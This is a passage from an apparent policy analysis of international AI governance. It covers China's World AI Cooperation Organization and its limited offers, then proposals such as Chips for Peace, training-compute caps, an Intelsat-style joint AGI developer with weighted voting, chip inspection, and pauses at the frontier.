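Eight countries signed at the end of July, most of them at or around a ceremony that Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) describes. The table uses SESEC's list of the first 37 members and its regional groupings.

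| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
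| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half of the world's people and territory. Their share of the world's population is closer to 40 percent, and more than four in ten of those people live in China.

No member of the G7 or the European Union is on the list. India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Saudi Arabia are also absent, so WAICO does not include the whole Global South. India had instead joined the American-led Pax Silica. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference and welcomed Chinese help against online fraud, but his country did not sign.

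### What is on offer

In a speech on 17 July, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. According to Caixin Global, he also promised to provide an AI weather-warning system called Mazu to 30 countries and to work with several regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to set up centres for applying AI.

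If all the training places went to the other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. At that rate, a country could staff the 30-person team in the earlier example, which ran a model for 300,000 civil servants, in a little over a year. This assumes the trainees are already engineers and the courses are long enough to teach them to run such a system. The places are also open to developing countries outside WAICO, so the average member will probably get fewer.

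The other offers do not depend on membership either. The African Union has 55 members, but only 13 of them were among the first 37 countries to join WAICO. Chinese open-weight models are available to anyone who can download and run them. A government that stays out therefore loses little beyond a say in the Council's decisions and access to any projects that members later reserve for themselves.

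China has made no comparable offer of chips. An action plan that several Chinese government departments issued on the day of Xi's speech calls for "more inclusive intelligent computing services", according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026). That phrase does not commit anyone to a number of chips, and China has few to spare. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference, reports in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written with Triolo and colleagues, that Chinese developers still rely largely on foreign Nvidia-class hardware to train frontier models, using partners abroad. Huawei's decision in September to keep its AI chips for the Chinese market made a large supply to WAICO members even less likely.

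There is little evidence on delivery. At a forum in Xiong'an in October, China released a progress report on its plan for building AI capacity in other countries, but that plan is separate from WAICO. Blablová describes WAICO as mostly a container for AI activities that China already runs with individual countries. Until WAICO starts work, any training or equipment that members receive will come through those programmes.

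Members also have no guarantee that the models will stay open. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights. Developers in Shanghai told Graylin that the government had not pressured them to close their models. He suggests that the developers may not have been informed, that officials may disagree, or that the restriction may be narrower than the reports implied. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so no general ban was in force by then.

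A written promise that members could keep downloading new Chinese models would be worth more than 27 training places a year. It would also limit China's freedom to restrict exports, which may be why China has not offered it.

### China's argument

Xi presented WAICO as a response to the Global South. He called for "a symphony of international cooperation" in which no country performs alone (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*). Poor countries missed much of the gain from earlier technologies, and he warned against "new historical injustice in AI". He said open-source models and training would let these countries use AI from the beginning, rather than waiting until rich countries chose to sell it.

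The speech had four themes: openness, human control over AI, respect among civilisations, and better global governance. Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named no country in that passage, but the phrase fits both the American chip controls and the June order on Anthropic's models.

The Chinese government repeated the argument in October, in the Xiong'an Vision and at the forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. Nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries and international organisations attended, according to Hu (2026), in *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area*. Commenting on the progress report on capacity-building, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called AI a "litmus test" for the global governance system and invited more countries to join WAICO, according to People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries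 to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).

China's record supports part of this case. Its companies have given away models that many governments could not have afforded to build. In Shanghai, Guterres praised this work. But China's 2025 rare-earth rules resembled the American restrictions it condemns, and Graylin notes that possible Chinese curbs on model exports would too.

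### Why governments joined

Several members hope for more than WAICO currently offers. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan proposed hosting WAICO's Central Asia office in his country and building a "digital bridge" with China, according to Caixin Global. The office would bring jobs and a steady flow of officials to Kazakhstan even if the organisation achieved little else. *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026) reports that Ethiopia's ministry of innovation described membership as a sign of its commitment to AI and international partnerships.

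Joining also requires little of members, far less than the nuclear bargain did. According to CCTV, membership does not affect their work with third parties or place "unnecessary" constraints on their development of AI. A member can send engineers to Shanghai and still buy an American service, if the United States will sell it.

American policy may have made China's offer more attractive. Blablová thinks that confusing and rapidly changing US rules, including the June order, could make China look like the steadier partner. This probably explains little about the timing, because China had proposed the organisation eleven months before that order. But unpredictable US rules give governments a reason to keep a second supplier available.

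### Influence and standards

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, argues in the CEIAS collection that China is building parallel institutions to make its approach to AI seem normal, an approach that gives each state wide authority over information within its borders. He thinks WAICO could have this effect without replacing any existing body, because institutions also gain influence by training officials, setting technical standards and bringing governments together.

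Suppose a WAICO working group agreed on a format for passing medical records between AI systems, based on one that Chinese companies already used. Health officials who had trained with that format would put it in their contracts, and an Indian or French supplier would have to redesign its product to compete, even though no government had voted to exclude it. SESEC, which compares WAICO with China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, considers it an open question whether members will have a real choice or simply adopt Chinese standards.

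Safety standards could spread political controls in the same way. Graylin's contacts close to Chinese regulators said that, in practice, "safety" meant security and control of information. A shared test might therefore check whether a chatbot avoids politically sensitive subjects as well as whether it helps criminals. Some governments would welcome this, but it could harm their citizens. But studies have also found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. Blablová suggests that stricter testing through WAICO could help correct this.

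Defenders can reply that WAICO reaches countries other initiatives have neglected. The UN's advisory body counted 118 states outside the main AI initiatives, and Pax Silica has sought partners that can strengthen the American supply chain. Lesotho and Togo have little to offer such a group. Telling them to refuse Chinese training because it comes with influence is unconvincing unless someone else offers to train their engineers.

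Graylin concludes that the critics are right about China's intentions, but that WAICO's work closely matches what the UN wants to pay for through its proposed fund. He recommends that Western governments join WAICO as observers and take part in its technical work instead of boycotting it. This seems sensible while the first standards are unwritten, because an observer can object to a biased draft before members build on it. But the Council decides whom to admit, and observers may have no vote.

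### The New Delhi commitments

Five months before the Shanghai signing, governments and companies met in New Delhi for the India AI Impact Summit. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which made wider access to AI one of its main aims. The declaration took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources. It also supported a shared collection of successful AI projects that other countries could copy.

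The New Delhi summit text had broader support, since both great powers agreed to it. But its commitments were voluntary and gave no country a fixed amount of compute or a right to use a particular model. China's promise of 5,000 places is small but easier to check. WAICO will also have a permanent staff who can follow up on promises between meetings, whereas responsibility for the summits passes from host to host. Neither arrangement would stop a supplier from withdrawing access.

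### What membership could change

WAICO adds most to absorption, because trained staff, a weather service that warns farmers in time and projects copied from other members could all help a country use models it can already get. Its effect on the distribution of compute will be close to zero unless China supplies chips. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia were all members when the United States imposed new chip licence requirements on them in November, and WAICO had no substitute to offer them.

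China stands to gain more than most members. Open models can bring it goodwill and future customers, and regular meetings give it an audience for the positions it takes at the UN. Members do not always follow those positions. Zambia, for example, worked with China to promote AI capacity-building at the UN and helped to found WAICO, but it abstained on Russia's AI resolution in November.

Membership could also help a country get better terms from American suppliers, because a ministry that can run a Chinese model has an alternative if an American company raises its price. But that bargaining power comes mainly from having the model, and India has it without being a member.

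The offer may become hard to sustain. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, points out in the CEIAS collection that companies can charge little for models that anyone may run. She doubts that Chinese developers will earn enough to keep up. The state could pay instead. If it did, the supply of new open models would depend even more on decisions in Beijing. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is already partly state-owned.

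## Proposals for an international AI agency or joint AI developer

Researchers have proposed international bodies that could give countries frontier models or take them away, which neither the UN's scientific panel nor the World AI Cooperation Organization can do. Some of these bodies would offer countries access to AI in return for limits on what they build, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear technology. Under other proposals, several governments would jointly own the leading AI developer and vote on what it does.

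### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher who used to work at OpenAI, adapted Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace to AI. He suggested that the United States and its democratic allies start a club open to most states willing to accept its rules. Each member would regulate frontier AI on its own territory to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. Members would also act together to keep high-risk models, and the chips needed to build them, away from states outside the club.

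Kenya, for example, would have to pass a law on frontier models and monitor its largest data centres. This would be a small burden, since no Kenyan company trains such models. In return, Kenya might choose cheap use of American models, help adapting them to Swahili, reserved computing power to run them, training for its engineers, or cash. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous abilities, so a health ministry could still train a small medical model as it liked.

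A central organisation would set safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members, as the IAEA's do, and members would review one another, as in the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. Powerful members would also use their own intelligence services to monitor compliance. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut off its access to frontier chips and models.

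The United States already cuts countries off from chips, and in June 2026 it did the same with two models. O'Keefe's plan would add obligations on the supplier. He expected members to want procedures that check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". Under such procedures, Britain might at least have had a hearing before it lost access to Fable 5.

The plan relies on governments to regulate their own companies. O'Keefe admits that governments may be lenient with national champions, and that it would be even harder to make a government regulate AI it is building for itself. He also leaves open who would pay for the organisation and whether China could join.

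### What members would receive

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible benefits into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. Price alone is a barrier to access in the poorest countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix and Microsoft do for other products, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

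For an agreement that depends on good behaviour, it matters what suppliers can take back.

| Benefit | What the recipient can do with it | What suppliers can do after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model as a service | Start at once, with few engineers | Close the account |
| Rented computing power | Run or adapt models of its choice | End the lease |
| Chips | Keep data and models at home | Refuse the next order |
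| Model weights | Run and alter a copy indefinitely | Withhold the next model |
| Money | Buy AI from anyone, or build power lines first | Stop later payments |

O'Keefe warns that a state could join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them. He therefore wants benefits that strengthen the recipients but would not undermine the agreement if one of them defected, which favours services and rented computing power. But Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that plans around such benefits is worse off than before if the supplier withdraws them, and that powerful states could use the threat of withdrawal to extract unrelated concessions.

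Rules on withdrawing services could ease this conflict but would not remove it. A treaty could require a vote of members before a cut-off, give hospitals several months' notice, and make suppliers pay in advance into a fund they do not control. Each measure would also weaken the penalty for cheating. A state that knows its services will continue for six months after a breach can use that time to find a substitute.

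Using all benefits as a reward raises a moral objection. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to create it. They cite the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Their argument implies that patients should not lose a medical service because their government trained a forbidden model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that AI is not yet necessary for most basic human rights, so the objection has limited force today. It would become stronger as hospitals came to depend on AI, which would also make the threat of withdrawal more effective.

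### Treaties that cap training

Limits on AI need a threshold that inspectors can check. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews recent proposals and recommends a conditional treaty, under which developers could use more than a set amount of computation to train a model only if they accepted strict oversight. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets the threshold at 10^27 operations. Anyone who wanted to use more would need approval from an international organisation and would have to show that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

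How long a machine takes to reach that line depends on its chips. Suppose an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, which allows for time it spends waiting for data. Then

days to reach the line = 10^27 ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400)

| Machine | Size in H100s | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 in Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 20 days |
| Huawei's centre at Horinger | 81,000 | About a year |
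| The servers for 300,000 civil servants in the earlier example | 560 | About 140 years |

A cap at this level would therefore bind a handful of companies, almost all of them American or Chinese, and leave nearly every government's own AI unrestricted. But better training methods get more ability out of the same computing power, so a fixed cap would permit stronger models each year. Forethought's draft lets the organisation change the cap. If the organisation kept lowering it, the cap would eventually restrict middle powers that had never been near the frontier.

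### How Intelsat shared satellites

Joint ownership has a precedent in Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global communications satellite system. In the early 1960s the United States had the best satellite technology and enough money to build a system alone, but it chose to work with partners. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US government wanted a quick success in its space race with the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. The government also expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private network that mainly served rich countries.

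The American government kept the first talks on Intelsat small. It left out the UN because it feared Soviet delays and a rule of one vote per country. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European states signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the necessary law. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached all inhabited continents in 1969.

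Intelsat's members paid for its satellite system in proportion to fixed quotas, which also set their votes. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of how much each country would use the system. The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61 percent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Canada 3.75. The American share of the planned $200 million cost was $122 million. Within the system, members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties.

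The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, required its votes plus at least 12.5 from other members. Britain and France together had 14.5, but Britain and Canada had only 12.15. If members had not agreed on certain urgent matters after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra votes. Britain had 8.4. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely.

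Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, and the allies accepted these terms because the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. Its voting article, reproduced by Japan's space agency JAXA, limited any one governor on the board to 40 percent of the votes. A substantive decision needed either two thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of how many votes the supporters held. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could therefore overrule the United States. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, then lost business to regional satellites and undersea cables. Its members privatised it in 2001.

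### An Intelsat for artificial general intelligence

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a similar body to build artificial general intelligence. It describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, but the plan is more detailed than most of its kind. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four provide essential parts of the chip supply chain. Forethought leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member.

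The organisation would hire one or more companies to do the work and pay for training runs several times larger than those companies could otherwise afford. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the organisation. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

| Status | Access to AI | Money and votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founding member | Frontier chips, and a say over when to deploy models | Profits and votes in proportion to investment |
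| Other member state | Frontier chips | The same, for the shares it buys |
| Company that buys shares | No special access | Profits but no votes |
| Non-member in good standing | Models that the organisation chooses to offer as a service, and trade in AI products | A part of a free 10 percent of the shares |
| State not in good standing | None, and no AI-related trade | None |

To stay in good standing, a state must keep below the training cap, prove that it has done so, and not attack members. The project therefore also gives states access in exchange for accepting limits, and for most of the world it would work much like Chips for Peace.

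### When the other states could outvote the United States

Suppose a state has a share s of the votes in a weighted voting system, and a measure needs a share t to pass. The state can pass the measure alone if s is at least t. It can block the measure if s is more than 1 − t, because the other states then cannot reach t without it.

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. All countries in good standing would divide 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, including deploying a model, publishing its weights and deciding whether a country is in good standing, would need a two-thirds majority.

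Suppose the United States wants to declare that Brazil is no longer in good standing, which would end Brazil's trade in AI, and that states have bought all the shares for sale and every share votes. The United States has 52 percent of the votes and needs 66.7 percent, so it must get 14.7 percent from others. Its eight fellow founders have 15 percent, which is just enough if they all agree. If they had equal holdings and one of them refused, the motion would get 65.1 percent and fail unless another country supported it. Countries friendly to Brazil could therefore protect it from an American order like the one of June 2026.

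The other states could not make the United States do anything. If they all wanted to publish the weights of a medical model and the United States objected, they would lose the vote with 48 percent.

| Rules | US share of votes | When other states can block a US proposal | When they can overrule the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | 61 percent | On the fourteen listed matters, if too few votes join the United States | Never |
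| Intelsat, from 1973 | At most 40 percent | If at least four governors with more than a third of the votes object | If all but three governors agree |
| Forethought's plan | 52 percent | On major decisions, if states with more than a third of the votes object | Never |

Smaller states could lose this protection if companies bought the shares, because company shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the organisation counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the vote, and could take even major decisions alone. The plan's summary includes a safeguard against this, which is that two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree. That requirement is missing from the draft treaty, so governments that took up the plan would need to restore it.

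Poorer countries would have very little influence. The plan would divide half of the free shares equally among all countries in good standing and half by population, which would give Kenya about 0.06 percent and India about 1 percent. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would have a seat on the board. Forethought concedes that this arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one nation deciding everything.

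### Counting chips

Inspectors cannot account for copies of a model as they do for uranium, so both designs rely on checking the computing that goes into a model before it exists. By the calculation above, a developer needs about 79,000 H100s to pass 10^27 operations within a year. Inspectors could ignore the millions of smaller installations and look for sites of roughly that size, which use enough electricity and cooling to be visible from space.

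Estimates made from outside would not be precise enough, so inspectors would have to enter the sites. Cottier and Bye's range for Horinger, 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, is too wide to show whether the site could pass the line in a year. Inspectors would also have to find hidden chips, including those smuggled into China. Devices built into chips might one day report how the chips have been used, but O'Keefe notes that nobody yet knows how well these devices would resist a determined government.

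Joint ownership would make inspection easier because any very large training run outside the organisation would be a violation. The planners of 1946 reasoned the same way. Neither design deals well with the theft of a finished model, which can run on far fewer chips than training requires. Forethought therefore proposes encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founders. If engineers can make this work, thieves in one country could not steal a usable copy.

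The counting problem does not prevent a cap on new training by declared developers, but it makes it impossible to guarantee that nobody will secretly use a dangerous model that already exists.

### What the leader would gain

The United States can already sell AI abroad, withdraw it and keep its lead without giving other countries a vote. An international agency or a joint developer would take away some of that freedom, and at the Security Council in September the United States warned against any drift towards global governance.

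Forethought replies that the United States would keep control of most decisions and gain partners to share the cost, foreign researchers who might not help a purely American project, and a secure supply of chips. If it refused, allies could withhold lithography machines, close their markets, or start a rival project. O'Keefe adds that a generous offer would compete with China's in developing countries.

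Intelsat shows that a leading state may share a technology without pressure, but the United States had unusual motives in 1964. It wanted the world to see it cooperating, and a global satellite network needed ground stations in other countries. A frontier AI model can earn money and help the American armed forces without any foreign partner. But the United States depends much more on foreign suppliers for AI than it did for satellites, which gives its allies more leverage than they had in 1964. They have been slow to use it, and left the G7 summit in Evian in June without an exemption from the ban on Anthropic's models.

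The incentive could change if American leaders came to believe that AGI was close and that other nuclear powers might sabotage a purely national project. Sharing ownership would then give the United States some protection, but believing AGI was close would also make the American lead seem more valuable. Chesterman (2026), a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, doubts that good design will be enough. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, he argues that major changes to global institutions have required a crisis, and that writers who say what "we" should do about AI skip over whether the states and companies with power have any reason to do it. His argument explains why neither design has found a government sponsor. It also gives a reason to work out the details now, because ministers in a crisis will probably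 adopt a plan that already exists.

### Dangerous abilities

Wider access to advanced AI puts hacking and biological knowledge within reach of more people. Intelsat's members faced a milder version of this problem, because a rocket that launches a satellite can also carry a warhead. They shared the satellites but not the rockets, and their rules on inventions exempted anything related to launchers. Useful and dangerous capabilities are harder to separate in AI, since Mythos 5's ability to find software flaws could help attackers as well as defenders.

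Suppliers can still share AI while keeping some control. Dennis and colleagues recommend offering a powerful model as a service at first, so the developer can block harmful requests and stop users from removing the safeguards. Money and electricity lines carry almost no risk of such misuse. The same paper suggests donors start with digital infrastructure and uses of AI in health or farming. The least risky benefits are therefore also among the most useful to a country with few engineers.

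This reply is weaker for middle powers, which mostly want chips, weights and the newest models. It also leaves open how sharing would affect competition. Sharing money can make a state that is behind less eager to race, because it has more to lose, but sharing technology can make it more eager. Some models of AI competition that Dennis and colleagues cite suggest that a state far behind may not race, while one that has received enough help to have a chance will. A body set up to reduce risk would do better to share the output of frontier models widely but share the means of making them with very few states.

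### Concentrated power

A single organisation with the only licence to build the most capable AI could become more powerful than any government, and whoever took control of it would gain that power. Forethought lists concentration and abuse of power among the disadvantages of its plan compared with regulated private companies. It still tentatively prefers the plan because it thinks the most likely alternative is American domination without any foreign check.

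Its main safeguards are physical. The leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and nobody could decrypt a model without the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These safeguards would restrain the United States more than its 52 percent of the votes suggests, since an American president who seized the data centres in Tennessee could not use them without six founders' consent. They would fail if American engineers had already copied a model or disabled the switches. Hackers could also target the switches in any of the nine capitals.

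Chips for Peace would avoid a monopoly on AI development, because private companies in many countries could keep competing under common rules. It would, however, concentrate power over the supply of chips. The members that make chips would decide who may have them, and non-members would have nowhere else to buy large numbers. A second supplier would protect buyers better than any voting rule, but it would also let a state that broke the safety rules escape the penalty. The proposal therefore cannot provide both full enforcement and real independence for buyers.

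Leaving China out of the core could lead to preventive war, because Beijing would see a coalition of American allies building superintelligence as a sudden shift in power. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that the two countries should jointly back one leading laboratory. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mostly by people at Chinese institutions, calls for a system centred on the UN and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. A joint laboratory would address the fear of falling behind more directly than a UN forum could. But it would also require each government to trust the other with its best technology, and the United States currently does not let China rent American chips without a licence.

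### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China reached a narrow understanding on AI incidents in autumn 2026, as New York University's Center on International Cooperation noted in its account of the UN's meetings. This understanding is much more limited than an international AI agency or a joint developer. It does not give other states access to models or chips, and it did not stop the United States from restricting Chinese companies' use of rented chips in November.

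Narrow agreements of this kind can still be worth having. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships and aircraft at sea. The agreement did not limit either navy, but it gave officers a way to discuss accidents before politicians had to. If an AI agent from one country damaged a power grid in the other, an early explanation could keep the accident from being mistaken for an attack. Third countries would benefit from the reduced tension but would need their own arrangement to learn what had happened.

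### Slowing the frontier

An international body could also slow frontier development. Forethought wants its project to have at least a temporary monopoly partly for this reason, and thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Governments could also cap what models can do, and raise the cap only when developers show that their safeguards are adequate.

A cap on AI capability would need an agreed measure, and developers could game a poor one. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word fragment a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. A state could evade a cap based on perplexity by training a model that predicts text rather badly but writes excellent software for cyberattacks.

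The effect of a pause on states behind the frontier depends on who has to stop. If the American laboratories paused for six months and everyone else continued, developers of open-weight models, who trail by roughly four to eight months, could close most of the gap, though perhaps not all of it, since some of them train their models on the leaders' outputs, a practice called distillation. Governments that rely on downloaded models would then have models close to the best available. Because a pause would let others catch up, the US government would probably accept one only with tighter controls on chips and distillation, which would leave those governments with less access than before.

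A limit that bound every developer would treat latecomers better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, because they could reach the same level as the leaders. However, each increase would depend on proof of safety, and the largest laboratories have the most staff and computing power to produce it. If those laboratories wrote the test, they could delay smaller competitors. An international body that ran the tests and helped poorer countries' developers take them would reduce that advantage, and it would need much less authority than one that owned the models.
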